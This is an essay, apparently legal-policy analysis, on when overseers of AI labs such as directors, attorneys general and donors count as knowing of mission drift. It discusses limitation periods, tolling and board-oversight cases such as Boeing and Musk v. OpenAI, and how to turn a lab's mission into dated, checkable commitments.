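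A reassurance did protect the listener in the California Supreme Court's *Hobart v. Hobart Estate Co* (1945). Walter Hobart owned shares in a family company and was in a dispute over his father's will. Greene, the company's president and lawyer, insisted that he sell the shares as part of a settlement. By Hobart's account, Greene told him that they were worth no more than $25 each and that nobody knew the company better than Greene did. Greene denied this, but admitted that he had thought they were worth $55. Hobart had believed they were worth $100 or more, and knew of a $40 appraisal, for which Greene had an explanation. When his own lawyer asked whether he wanted to investigate further, Hobart answered, "I will take his word."

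He sold in January 1936, spent most of the next five years in Europe, and sued in June 1941, within months of hearing that he might have been cheated. The court held that the three-year limit did not bar his suit, because a jury could find that Greene's statements had lulled him and that nothing he learned afterwards should have made him suspicious. The court also said that when one person owes another a fiduciary duty, as Greene did here, facts that would normally call for investigation may not arouse suspicion.

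Hobart and the investors in Frontier all trusted management and asked no more questions. But Hobart had a definite figure from a fiduciary and then heard nothing to contradict it, whereas the Frontier investors had a general promise from people whose previous promise had just failed.

| | Reliance is more reasonable if | Reliance is less reasonable if | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What management says | It states a fact or a step taken | It expresses hope or commitment | *LC Capital* |
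| Who says it | The speaker owes the listener a fiduciary duty and knows far more | The speaker owes no such duty, or the listener already distrusts them | *Hobart*; *Miller* |
| Whether the listener can check it | The listener checks and finds nothing wrong, or checking would take an expert | The listener has the means to check, has reason to, and does not | *Hobart*; *Miller* |
| What else is known | Public facts fit the statement | Filings contradict it, or the problem comes back | *Tyson*; *LC Capital* |

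The third row is awkward for overseers. A checkable statement deserves more trust, because lying is riskier when others can check. But if the statement is easy to check and other facts already look bad, a court will ask why nobody checked. Hobart was not treated as knowing, partly because testing what Greene told him would have required an appraisal of city buildings, mines and timberland.

### What a diligent inquiry would have found

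Suspicion does not always start the time limit for suing, because some investigations would have found nothing. In *Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2005), Brandi Fox had serious complications after stomach surgery in April 1999 and sued her surgeon in time. In August 2001 the surgeon testified that the hospital's stapler had caused leaks in earlier patients. Fox added the stapler's manufacturer to her suit that November, long after the one-year limit would have expired if it had started with her injury. The California Supreme Court held that the time limit for each claim starts only when a reasonable investigation would have revealed a factual basis for it.

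A claimant who relies on this rule must state when and how they discovered the facts, and why they could not have done so earlier despite being diligent. The rule also has a limit, which protects people whose inquiry would have turned up one kind of wrong when the real cause was "of a wholly different sort", in the court's words quoted by Advocate Magazine's *Unwinding the statute-of-limitations clock*. A donor who suspects a lab of overpaying its executives may not be on notice that it has secretly given away its research, but one who suspects it of turning into an ordinary business is probably on notice of most ways in which it might be doing so. Altman apparently never told Musk that OpenAI had moved its staff and assets, but Musk would still have had to show that a donor who asked in 2019 could not have found out.

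Federal securities law used to treat investors who ignored warnings of fraud more harshly than those who investigated. Under *LC Capital*, an investor who ignored the warnings was treated as knowing about the fraud from the day they appeared, but one who investigated was treated as knowing only from the day a reasonable investigation would have exposed it. The US Supreme Court abandoned this distinction in *Merck & Co. v. Reynolds* (2010). Investors said that Merck had misled them about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx. Merck answered that a regulator's warning letter and patients' lawsuits had put them on inquiry notice, meaning they had reason to investigate, more than two years before they sued. The Court held that inquiry notice does not start the two-year period for suing. The period starts when the investor discovers the facts of the violation, or when a reasonably diligent investor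 would have done so, and those facts include the company's intent to deceive.

This rule is much more lenient to plaintiffs than California's. Jolly's suspicion was enough to start her period, whereas an investor in Merck's position must be able to learn something about what the executives knew before the period starts. Private notes like Brockman's could therefore greatly affect the deadline in a securities case. But the statute, which Proskauer quotes, sets an outer limit of five years from the violation, however well management hid it. In New York, a fraud claimant has six years from the fraud or two years from when they could have discovered it, whichever is later. *AXA Versicherung AG Ex Rel. Albingia Versicherungs AG v. New Hampshire Insurance*, a 2010 Second Circuit decision, repeats that a person who "shuts his eyes" to suspicious facts counts as knowing them.

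An invented example shows how widely these rules can differ. A lab moves its researchers out of its charity on 1 March 2021. On 1 June an overseer hears of the move and becomes suspicious, but accepts a vague public assurance from the chief executive and asks no questions. A proper inquiry would have taken until 1 December to uncover the contract that proves the wrongdoing.

| Rule | Date on which the clock starts |
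|---|---|
| Delaware | 1 March, or at the latest 1 June if a ground for tolling applies |
| California | 1 June, or 1 December if the overseer proves that an inquiry would have found no basis for the claim before then |
| Federal securities law under *LC Capital* | 1 June, because the overseer made no inquiry |
| Federal securities law since Merck | 1 December, if the contract also reveals an intent to deceive |

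The comparison is useful even if the overseer is not an investor, though a donor could not choose the federal rule. The gap between the dates may be years in practice, because a lab can take a long time to hand over a contract.

### What pauses the clock, and until when

A claimant who is late under these rules can still argue that something paused the clock, or that the defendant should not benefit from the delay, and four such arguments matter to overseers. In Delaware, any pause, known as tolling, ends once the claimant is on inquiry notice. The judge in *Tyson* wrote that this is true even if the defendant tried every available deception, as long as the claimant was not fooled or should not have been.

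**Fraudulent concealment** applies when the defendant hid the wrong. In Delaware the claimant must identify an act of "actual artifice" that kept them from the facts or, in the version quoted by Widener Law, led them "away from the truth". Keeping quiet is usually not enough. In *Ryan v. Gifford* (2007), another Court of Chancery decision, directors of a technology company had allegedly backdated executives' share options to days when the price was low, while the company told shareholders in its filings that it priced options at market value on the day it granted them. The judge paused the time limit for suing and said that shareholders did not have to run complicated statistics to detect the backdating. The useful evidence for an overseer is therefore a specific false statement, such as a lab's claim that it has transferred no intellectual property when it has, rather than silence on the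 subject.

**Equitable estoppel** prevents a defendant from using a deadline that its own words caused the claimant to miss. It applies after the period for suing has ended, whereas tolling changes when that period runs. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 456. Defendant Estopped From Asserting Statute of Limitations Defense* (2025) requires the claimant to prove that the defendant said or did something that made the claimant think a lawsuit would be unnecessary, that the claimant relied on it and so missed the deadline, as a reasonable person might have done, and that the claimant sued diligently after discovering the need. If the defendant had promised to put things right, the claimant must also prove that the promise turned out to be false after the period ended.

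The defendant need not have acted in bad faith, so an honest executive's mistaken assurance can count. In *Shaffer v. Debbas* (1993), which the Judicial Council of California cites, the claimants had relied on a promise to repair their property without a lawsuit. The appeal court held that a jury could find it reasonable for them to have delayed even a separate claim for personal injury. But most reassurances about a mission would not count, because they concern the mission and not the need to sue. A donor would have a reason to delay suing if told "Give us until June to restore the charity's control and you won't have to go to court," but not if told "We remain a nonprofit at heart."

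**Reliance on a fiduciary** pauses Delaware's time limit for suing while the claimant reasonably trusts someone who owes them loyalty. It requires no deception, so it is the ground for a pause that best suits an overseer whom management keeps reassuring. Midpage's *Ontario Provincial Council of Carpenters* summarises a suit in which Walmart's shareholders relied on this ground. The suit concerned a settlement between Walmart and the US drug enforcement agency that had expired in March 2015, so the shareholders were too late unless the time limit had been paused. They said that the directors had concealed the settlement and reassured them. The directors said that the many opioid lawsuits in 2016 and 2017 had given the shareholders enough warning. The court refused to dismiss the claims at that early stage, because lawsuits about opioids in general did not necessarily reveal an undisclosed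 settlement. The pause may have lasted until the news organisation ProPublica reported on the settlement in March 2020.

California courts reach a similar result by different reasoning. They expect less diligence from someone who deals with a fiduciary, as they did from Hobart, but they do not excuse someone who has become suspicious, as in Miller's case. In both states an overseer first has to show that management owed a duty to them and not only to the organisation. Musk tried to do this by arguing that his gifts had created a charitable trust.

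Courts that accept the doctrine of **adverse domination** pause the time limit for an organisation to sue wrongdoers while those wrongdoers dominate its board. Directors who have harmed a charity are unlikely to make it sue them. Maryland's highest court adopted the doctrine in *Hecht v. Resolution Trust Corporation* (1994), after a government agency took over a failed savings institution and sued its former directors. If wrongdoers had been a majority of the board, the court would presume that the institution could not have known of its claim. The directors could rebut this by showing that someone else had known of the claim and had both the ability and the motive to sue.

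Other courts are less willing to pause the limitation period. Some do so only if the wrongdoers completely controlled the organisation, and in *FDIC v. Dawson* (1993) the Fifth Circuit, applying Texas law, refused to do so where directors had merely been negligent. The doctrine also protects only the organisation's own claims. It might help a new board of the OpenAI Foundation that wanted to sue its predecessors, but it could not have helped Musk, because he could bring his own claim without anyone's permission.

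### Why gradual drift fits these rules badly

Courts built these rules around events with a clear date, such as an operation or a share sale. Drift has no such date, and the usual rule is strict. A decision quoted by the Judicial Council of California holds that the time limit for suing starts with the first actionable injury, however slight, "even if the injury will linger or compound". If a lab hands its research to a company in 2019 and the charity grows weaker every year afterwards, the time limit still runs from 2019.

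A series of small steps can also give a person reason for suspicion sooner. In *LC Capital* the court noted that many companies take a single charge without anyone suspecting misconduct, but that three growing charges for the same purpose should have alarmed investors. Similarly, one change to a lab's structure may have an innocent explanation, but after three changes that all weaken the mission, a judge may well tell an overseer that the pattern was obvious.

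A claimant who sues late over a series of wrongs may try to rely on either of two doctrines. The continuing-violation doctrine treats the series as one wrong that ends with its last act, so a suit in time for the last act is in time for all of them. Courts seldom allow this outside particular fields, such as workplace harassment. Under continuous accrual, each wrong has its own limitations period. The California Supreme Court distinguished the two in *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013). Aryeh leased copiers and paid by the page, and he said Canon kept charging him for test copies its own technicians had made. He had noticed the problem years before he sued. The court refused to treat the charges as one continuing violation, but it let him pursue those from the four years before his suit.

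Suppose a lab promised a donor that it would spend a fifth of its computing power on safety research each year, but fell short every year from 2019 to 2025. If the donor sued in July 2026 under a three-year limitation period, continuous accrual would save the claims for 2023 to 2025 but not the four earlier ones. It would not let the donor undo a 2019 restructuring, because that was a single completed act and the lab breached no recurring duty by leaving it in place. Continuous accrual therefore helps overseers who have obtained promises that a lab must keep every year. Musk's argument from gradual change was instead about discovery, and would have saved the whole claim if it had succeeded.

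Delaware has moved towards the same compromise. In Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund v. Collis (2022), shareholders of the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen accused its directors of ignoring years of warnings about opioids. The court had to decide how to date a failure that consisted largely of not acting. According to Hogan Lovells' *Lebanon County Employees’ Retirement Fund v. Collis*, it treated the directors' decisions and conscious failures to decide as a sequence of wrongful acts, each with its own time limit for suing. The judge called this a "Goldilocks regime" between an approach too favourable to defendants and one too favourable to claimants. Hogan Lovells also explain that the court counted the three years back from the shareholders' request for the company's records, not from the day they sued.

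Collis is probably the most helpful decision for anyone trying to hold a board accountable for drift, since ignoring a safety problem for years looks more like the conduct in that case than like Fox's operation. But the shareholders' fraudulent concealment argument failed because they had not pleaded specific facts, according to McCarter & English's *Delaware Court of Chancery Addresses Issue of First Impression*. The decision also came from a single trial judge, and the governance scholar Charles Elson said in Bloomberg Law's *AmerisourceBergen Spat Gives Investors Edge in Corporate Suits* that its influence was hard to predict without a ruling from the Delaware Supreme Court.

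### Stopping the clock by agreement

If overseers sue at the first suspicion, they may damage a lab that has done nothing wrong, but if they wait for proof, they may lose the claim. They can avoid this choice with a tolling agreement, a contract in which the possible defendant agrees that a stretch of time will not count towards the limitations period, usually while the two sides exchange documents or negotiate. For example, a three-year period that began on 1 March 2024 would end on 1 March 2027. If the parties pause it from 1 September 2026 to 1 September 2027, the remaining six months run afterwards, and the deadline becomes 1 March 2028.

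The agreement should name every possible defendant, including executives and affiliated companies, because a lab's signature may not bind its chief executive or its largest investor. It should describe the claims broadly, say how either side can end the pause and with how much notice, and state that signing admits nothing. An ordinary agreement will not revive an expired claim, so the overseer has to ask before the deadline passes. California requires a signed document and limits each waiver of the deadline to four years, though the parties can renew it. Delaware lets a written contract worth at least $100,000 set its own period for claims under it, up to 20 years, so a large donor could set that period in the gift agreement before any dispute arises.

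Management has a reason to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline to sue, because the overseer may otherwise sue immediately. If management refuses while insisting that the mission is intact, the refusal is informative, and the overseer should stop treating the talks as a reason to wait. Courts will consider evidence of settlement talks when someone argues estoppel, but the overseer would then be arguing about the deadline after missing it. A formal request for the company's records may work better. CA3blog's *New opinion* reports that in Norman v. Elkin the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, corrected a lower court that had ruled out any tolling for a shareholder who was already on inquiry notice before going to court for the company's records. The shareholder still had to persuade the lower court that tolling was justified, so this route is much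 less certain than a signed agreement.

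## Which overseers should be held to know, and how soon

Courts usually ask what a reasonable person in the overseer's position would have found out, and an AI lab's overseers differ greatly in what they can find out. If a lab signs a contract that gives away its research, a director can ask to read the contract and an attorney general can demand a copy, but a donor can only email the lab, which may not reply.

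Being held to know also has different consequences for different overseers. Directors who knew of a problem and did nothing may have to pay damages, so holding that they knew early puts pressure on the people who supervise management most closely. For attorneys general and donors, the time limit for suing may start once they are held to know, so holding that they knew early mostly protects management.

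### Directors may rely on management until they have reason to doubt it

A board could not function if its members had to verify everything the staff told them. Section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* therefore makes directors "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information, opinions, reports or statements from its officers and employees. The word "statements" is broad enough to cover a chief executive telling the board that the mission is intact. The section also applies to corporations without shareholders, unless their charters provide otherwise, so it should cover the directors of the OpenAI Foundation. It does not mention trustees like Anthropic's, who elect directors but are not directors themselves.

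California sets more conditions for nonprofit directors. Under Corporations Code section 5231 (Public.law), they may rely on officers they believe to be reliable and competent if they make a reasonable inquiry when the circumstances call for one and know nothing that makes the reliance unwarranted. A director who meets these conditions is not personally liable, even if the board's decisions defeat the charity's purpose.

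Suppose a lab's chief executive tells the board every quarter that safety work is on track, while the board's own papers show the safety team shrinking from 100 people to 40. A director who asks no questions has probably lost the protection of the California rule, because the figures were reason enough to inquire. In Delaware, someone suing the director for poor oversight would have to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing a failure to inquire.

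Delaware courts apply that test in Caremark claims, named after a 1996 decision. As Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues explain in *Boeing* (2021), shareholders can win by showing either that the directors completely failed to set up a system for reporting the company's most important risks to the board, or that they had one but failed to monitor it, for example by consciously ignoring warnings, or "red flags". Delaware courts rank these among the hardest claims in company law to win, and for decades judges dismissed almost all of them before trial.

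That began to change with Marchand v. Barnhill in 2019. Blue Bell sold only ice cream, and three people died after listeria contaminated its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit go ahead because it alleged that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors*, the shareholder built the case from the company's own records. The decision suggests that a court may infer a breach if the board's regular reports contain nothing about a critical safety issue, as a summary on JD Supra points out, so directors cannot defend themselves by saying that nobody told them.

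Boeing's directors lost at least the first stage of their case, even though management had reassured them. Two 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. Zurn (2021), in *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, found that no board committee was responsible for overseeing airplane safety. Employees had raised concerns internally, but the company's whistleblower process had no link to the board. According to Kramer Levin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Allows Caremark Claim to Proceed Against Boeing Directors*, management took more than a week to tell the board about the first crash, then blamed the crew and called the fleet safe, contrary to news reports and the aviation regulator. The board decided not to investigate, and the second plane crashed a month later.

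Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* reports that the court criticised Boeing's directors for having "passively accepted" management's word that the plane was safe. The court also found that the directors had shown they knew what proper oversight required, because they had publicly boasted of safety precautions that Boeing was not taking. A court could draw the same inference about a lab's board that advertises a rigorous safety review it does not carry out.

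These allegations never went to trial. Zurn decided only that the shareholders' case was strong enough to continue, and the directors later agreed to a $237.5 million settlement, according to JD Supra. After the second crash, a director urged colleagues to take safety more seriously and described how another company did it. It also seems unfair that the court treated this as evidence that the board knew it was failing. This gives cautious people a reason to keep quiet, as does the rule in Miller v. Bechtel, which counted a lawyer's questions as a sign of suspicion.

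Caremark claims only partly fit mission drift. Courts call a risk "mission-critical" when it is central to a company's business, as food safety is for an ice cream maker. The safety of an AI lab's models would surely qualify. A gradual departure from a charitable purpose is less certain to, although a lawyer could argue that keeping to the purpose is a charity's most basic legal duty. Most of these claims also follow a disaster, and drift may never produce one. But shareholders who can show that a board had no reporting system at all don't need to find a dramatic warning. If a lab's board papers cover revenue at every meeting for five years and never mention the mission, that absence may be better evidence than any single step the lab took.

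### Attorneys general have ten years in California

California's attorney general has the main responsibility for supervising the state's charities and can investigate whether a charity is carrying out its stated purposes. Government Code section 12596 also gives the attorney general an unusually long time to sue a charity, its directors and officers, or anyone who aided a violation. The limit is ten years after the claim accrued, compared with three years for Musk's charitable trust claim.

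The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 556 (Irwin)* (2015) justifies the longer, ten-year period by the complexity of charity cases and the work it takes to uncover fraud. Misconduct at a charity often continues for years, as does drift. The ten-year period dates from 1965, but at first it did not cover outsiders who helped with the misconduct. The attorney general sued Help Hospitalized Veterans, a charity accused of diverting more than $4.3 million to golf memberships, condominiums and executive pay, along with a fundraising firm that had allegedly misled more than 40,000 potential donors. The court applied the ordinary three-year limit to the firm and ended the case against it. Since 2016 the ten-year period has covered outsiders too, so the attorney general now has ten years to sue an investor who helped a lab break its charitable duties.

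The statute does not mention discovery, so a cautious attorney general would count the time limit from the event itself. OpenAI moved its staff and nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit some time after March 2019. A claim over that transfer would therefore last until at least March 2029, unless the attorney general gave it up when negotiating the 2025 restructuring.

An attorney general who has time to sue may still choose not to. Garrison's *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision in the Musk vs. OpenAI Lawsuit* (2025) quotes Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, as saying that this "may be a rare case where an AG finds it worthwhile". For most charities, then, the long period for suing preserves a power that the attorney general seldom uses.

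### Regulators cannot plead ignorance when they seek penalties

The US Supreme Court was much stricter with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices financial markets, in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013). The SEC accused managers of an investment firm of secretly letting one client trade rapidly in and out of a mutual fund. The trading ended in August 2002, and the SEC sued in April 2008. The law allowed five years to seek civil penalties, so the SEC needed the discovery rule. The Court unanimously refused to apply it and ruled that the five years began when the fraud occurred.

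The law firm Gibson Dunn (2013), which had filed a brief supporting the winning side, sets out the Court's reasons. The discovery rule exists for victims who may not know that anyone has harmed them, but the SEC's "very purpose" is to root out fraud, and it can subpoena documents and witnesses and pay whistleblowers. The Court also doubted that judges could determine when a large agency knew something. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Rejects SEC's Ability to Seek Civil Penalties* (2013) quotes the Court's description of an agency "with hundreds of employees, dozens of offices, and several levels of leadership". If a junior analyst in one office reads a worrying document, it is hard to say whether the agency now knows.

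In *Gabelli*, the Court made the SEC's knowledge of a fraud irrelevant to the five-year limit on seeking penalties, without finding that the agency had known or should have known. The decision does not limit injunctions, and it left open whether fraudulent concealment could pause the five years. For AI labs, it matters mainly once they sell shares to the public. If a listed lab lied to investors about its safety spending in 2027 and hid the lie until 2033, the SEC would probably be too late to fine it unless a court accepted concealment as a reason for more time.

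### Which donors can sue at all

Most donors cannot sue over mission drift, so when they learned of it makes no legal difference to them. The January 2026 order in Musk's case, published by FindLaw, traces how California came to let some donors sue. Before 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. In Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians, the California Supreme Court extended that right to people with a special interest in the trust, such as its trustees, partly because leaving enforcement to one official was impractical. The court excluded the general public to protect charities from harassing lawsuits.

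In 2005 a California appeal court let a donor sue in L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation. The donor had funded a professorship in heart and chest surgery on the condition that the money would go to another medical school if UCLA broke the terms. It alleged that UCLA had not appointed a qualified professor. In 2012 the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, listed the person who creates a charitable trust among those who may enforce it, which the previous edition had expressly ruled out.

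Judge Gonzalez Rogers relied on this history when she let Musk sue. Her reading is generous to donors, and OpenAI disputed it, arguing that California's courts had never adopted the new wording. Even under her reading, a donor can sue only over a gift made for a specific purpose. Musk had no written gift agreement, and in March 2025 the judge called the question of whether he could sue a "toss-up", Garrison reports. A donor also can't get a court to modify or end a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party to the case, under Government Code section 12591, published by Public.law.

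Directors are in a better position than donors. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court explained that a director of a nonprofit public benefit corporation may sue to remedy a breach of its charitable trust. A dissenting director may therefore be able to sue when a worried donor cannot, and will have seen more of the documents.

### Arguments for holding overseers to know early

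The traditional argument, which the court relied on in *Jolly*, is that evidence decays. Musk's case illustrates this, because without a gift agreement, jurors in 2026 would have had to work out the terms of his donations from old emails and testimony about conversations almost a decade earlier. But when a lab drifts in small steps, some of the evidence emerges only later. Nobody suing in March 2019 could have pointed to Microsoft's later investments, and Brockman's private notes came to light only because Musk sued. The argument is therefore stronger for disputes about what the lab originally promised than for disputes about whether its later conduct amounts to a pattern.

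Other people also come to depend on the new structure. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and employees worked for equity in the company. A lawyer commenting on Wiblin and Chan Loui's *Emergency pod* (2025) argued that Musk had not asserted his rights while others invested money and effort, and that a court would have to consider their interests. This argument gets stronger when drift is gradual, because each step adds people who would lose if a court reversed it. The drift therefore becomes hardest to undo at about the time it becomes obvious.

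Still, an early deadline is a blunt way to protect innocent people, because it treats an engineer who joined in 2022 the same as an investor whose own executives wondered whether the donors knew. A court could instead hear the late claim and protect innocent people when it chooses the remedy. For example, it might leave the company intact and order the company to compensate the charity.

Early deadlines also give overseers a reason to look. Crowell & Moring thought *Gabelli* might push the SEC to investigate faster. An agency that can wait for a scandal and then claim ignorance may never build a team to read filings. The incentive works well on gradual drift if the overseer has the staff and legal powers to examine every step as it happens. It does little for a donor, who may look hard and find only the lab's press releases.

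### Arguments against holding them to know early

If a three-year period for suing starts with the first public sign of drift, managers who can reassure overseers until it ends may keep whatever they have taken. The exceptions for concealment and estoppel mostly cover specific false statements, so a well-advised executive will stay vague. Vague reassurances are usually enough when drift happens in small steps, because no single step is alarming. A director can reasonably be expected not to rely on them, since a director can ask for the contract, but a donor who stops believing management can do little except stop giving or sue.

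Another objection to holding that overseers knew about drift early is that those who believed an honest-sounding manager may end up worse off than those who assumed the worst. This objection weakens as small steps away from the mission add up, because by then a sensible overseer would ask for documents, and an honest manager loses little by supplying them.

The danger of premature suits is more serious. If a donor had sued OpenAI the week after it announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, a judge might well have decided that OpenAI had not broken any promise yet, because it had publicly promised to put the mission first and the nonprofit was still in control. If the donor had waited for stronger evidence, a later judge could have ruled that the time limit for suing began with the announcement. When drift is gradual, a claim can expire before there is enough evidence to support it, and an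 early deadline makes this more likely.

### A graded standard

These objections matter most for overseers who cannot make management answer their questions, while the arguments for early knowledge are strongest for those who can. This suggests that the more power an overseer has to compel disclosure, the sooner it should be held to know. It would be treated as knowing the facts from the day it would have found them by promptly using the powers it actually has.

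Some existing law supports a graded standard. *Gabelli* gave the SEC less leeway than a private victim because of the SEC's powers. California removes nonprofit directors' protection if they fail to inquire when they should. The California Supreme Court was lenient with Walter Hobart, who depended on a company president for figures he could not easily test. But none of these statutes and decisions adopts a graded standard as a general rule, so it remains a proposal, and some existing law conflicts with it. Delaware gives its strongest protection for relying on management to directors, the overseers with the best access to information. California gives its attorney general, who has wide powers to investigate, more time than Musk had. The U.S. Supreme Court also refused to ask when the SEC should have known, a question that a graded standard would require courts to answer.

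Suppose an attorney general, a donor and an imaginary trustee with a right to the charity's records all read OpenAI's announcement on 11 March 2019. The announcement disclosed a for-profit arm with capped returns but, by Musk's account, not the size of the cap or the transfer of assets. The example assumes that the trustee would have needed three months to get those facts from management, and the attorney general six. It also assumes that the donor had no inside information and could not have understood the change until Microsoft's $10 billion deal in January 2023.

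| Overseer | Existing law | Counts as knowing under the graded standard | Deadline if each then had three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee with a right to records | May rely on management at first, but must inquire once there are warning signs | June 2019 | June 2022 |
| California's attorney general | Ten years from accrual, so until at least March 2029 | September 2019 | September 2022 |
| Donor without inside information | Three years from suspicion, or from reason to suspect | January 2023 | January 2026 |

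The last column shows a possible problem, since the public's main representative would have lost its claim two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, while a private donor could still have sued more than three years later. Lawmakers who adopted a graded standard would therefore have to decide separately when an overseer must start looking and how long it then has to sue. California's ten-year limit on suing would fit well with an early duty to look. The trustee's early date makes sense for a different reason, because it would mainly hold the trustee responsible for doing nothing after June 2019.

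The standard would not have helped Musk. It excuses donors for not knowing, because they lack power, but his September 2020 post about Microsoft shows that he was already suspicious, and he sued more than three years later.

The standard for when overseers should be held to know would also have to depend on what they can find out. Anthropic's trustees can elect most of the board, but that power doesn't by itself give them a right to documents, so they should be held to know later than the directors they choose. An attorney general may have strong powers but no staff who understand AI. According to Crowell & Moring, New York's attorney general created a unit in November 2026 to enforce the state's AI safety laws and provide technical expertise for investigations. An office with such a unit has less excuse for missing signs of drift.

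A donor's lawyer might object that if a right to inspect the accounts brings the deadline forward, donors may think it safer not to ask for that right. A lab could also answer a request for records by sending far more than anyone can read. Boeing gave its shareholders more than 630,000 pages. A fair version of the standard would start the period only after the overseer had received the answer and had time to study it, and would exclude time that management spent stalling. Even then, the standard would be less predictable than a fixed period, and courts would have to assess each overseer's capacity case by case.

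### What scholars said about relying on private plaintiffs

The day after the verdict, Murray and Andhov (2026), law professors in Australia and New Zealand, wrote in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the case showed how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules for nonprofits. That is hard to dispute. Unlike most donors, Musk was rich, well informed and willing to spend years in court, and he still did not get an answer on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Murray and Andhov expect any appeal to stay on the narrow question of timing.

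Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in Fortune that AI safety should not depend on any one person, whether Musk or Altman. Gadinis wants labs to set safety policies through a documented process, make senior officers responsible for carrying them out, and report the results of compliance audits to an independent board committee. Courts would then review whether the board had taken the process seriously, as they already do when a board sells a company.

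This would give judges something more definite to examine than a mission statement. Directors would also count as knowing about drift sooner, because they would receive the audit results. But under the proposal the companies would audit themselves, so the board would still depend on management for its facts. Gadinis also does not say who would bring the case. Shareholders bring most such suits now, and they may welcome drift that raises the value of their shares.

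Chan Loui suggested in March 2025 that if attorneys general stayed silent, the judge in Musk's case could appoint a "special interest party" to represent the public. That would help only where someone had already brought a case in time.

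## Turning a mission into commitments that can be checked

To notice drift reliably, an overseer needs a fixed baseline, which is a dated record of what the lab promised. Without one, the overseer ends up comparing the lab with how it was last year, or with management's current account of the mission, and management can change both.

Researchers disagree about what mission drift is. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh*, define it as a gap that outsiders perceive between what an organisation does and what they think it stands for. Grimes and colleagues expect an organisation to try to close this gap by changing people's minds before it changes its conduct. It may play down the change in its activities, argue that the change fits the old purpose, or restate the purpose broadly enough to cover both old and new activities. They expect it to change how it governs itself only if people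 remain unconvinced. *Anchors Aweigh* illustrates this theory with company anecdotes but does not test it. Still, an overseer can prepare for a broader restatement of the mission by keeping the original, narrower wording.

Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, object that the theory assumes a single mission that everyone accepts. When an organisation pursues several goals, outsiders may have no clear reference point. In their example, a nanotechnology start-up that puts more money into research may be investing in future sales or drifting away from selling its technology. They also note that earlier work treated drift as slow and often recognised only in retrospect, which is a good reason to write the baseline early.

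Any AI lab that sells products to pay for a mission has the start-up's problem. Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014), in *The governance of social enterprises*, divide organisations that mix charity and business into two types, and Maretich, in *How Social Enterprises Can Protect Mission and Deliver Profit*, explains what to monitor in each. A "differentiated" organisation sells to one group to pay for helping another, so its overseers should check that higher profits lead to more help. An "integrated" one aims to help its own customers, so its overseers should check how it treats them. OpenAI is a mix of both, because its Foundation's shares are supposed to pay for charitable work and the company's models are supposed to benefit people directly. Its baseline should therefore cover both grants and model releases, so that overseers can detect a Foundation that gives nothing away as well as a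 rushed release.

### How researchers measured drift in microfinance

Microfinance institutions make very small loans to poor people, and critics have long suspected them of shifting to richer customers. The usual test is the average amount lent per borrower. Poorer people borrow less, so a rising average suggests that the lender is shifting away from them.

*Microfinance mission drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) uses rating agencies' data on 379 lenders in 74 countries from 1998 to 2008. The average loan, adjusted for local prices, was below $750 and did not rise over the period, even though income per head in developing countries nearly doubled. Lending to groups and to rural customers, two other signs of serving the poor, increased, although fewer lenders favoured women. A lender's average loan rose when its profit per client rose, but rising costs per client had a larger effect, so inefficiency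 may put a lender at more risk of drift than greed does.

These results are reassuring about the industry but less so about any one lender. The lenders had volunteered for ratings, mainly to attract funding, and the agencies usually gathered only about four years of data on each, which is a short period for observing slow drift. The industry average can also stay flat while older lenders drift toward larger loans, if new lenders start out making very small ones.

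A high or rising average loan size can also suggest mission drift where there is none. *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (Armendáriz and Szafarz, 2011) gives three other explanations: reliable borrowers earn larger loans over time, better-off customers may subsidise poor ones, and some regions have fewer very poor people to lend to.

Their model shows how hard it is to tell a subsidy from drift. In an invented example, a poor client costs a lender $10 after repayments, and the lender values helping a better-off client half as much as helping a poor one. If a better-off client costs $6, the lender does more good per dollar by staying with the poor. If the cost falls to $4, it does more good by its own standards if it drops the poor, which is drift. But if each better-off client brings in a $2 profit, the lender can use the money to serve more poor people. The average loan goes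 up both when the lender drops the poor and when it uses better-off clients to pay for serving them.

Armendáriz and Szafarz also compare Compartamos, a Mexican bank that critics often accuse of drift, with Grameen Bank in Bangladesh. In 2007 the average loan was $450 at Compartamos and $79 at Grameen. But income per head was about $14,500 in Mexico and $1,400 in Bangladesh, so Compartamos's loans were smaller relative to income, at roughly 3% of a year's income compared with nearly 6% for Grameen's.

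Revenue is as ambiguous a sign of mission drift in an AI lab as loan size is in a microfinance lender. It is easy to find, but it rises whether the lab is abandoning its mission or earning money to fund it. An overseer therefore needs several measures, preferably from someone other than the lab, and should ask in advance what innocent change could move each one.

### Writing the baseline

The overseer first collects all the lab's promises, including those in its founding documents, charter, tax filings, safety policies, gift agreements and executives' public pledges. The overseer then splits each promise into claims and gives each claim a measure, a threshold, a date and a source that the overseer can access. If any of these is missing, the overseer records the gap, because nobody can check the promise yet.

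Suppose a chief executive says that "safety comes first". An overseer could turn that into four claims. All the numbers here are illustrative.

| Claim | Measure | Threshold | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders test each model before release | Days that testers had the final model | At least 30 | Every release | The testers' dated report |
| Safety research gets a steady share of computing power | Safety teams' share of all chip-hours | At least 10% | End of each quarter | Usage logs, which an auditor checks |
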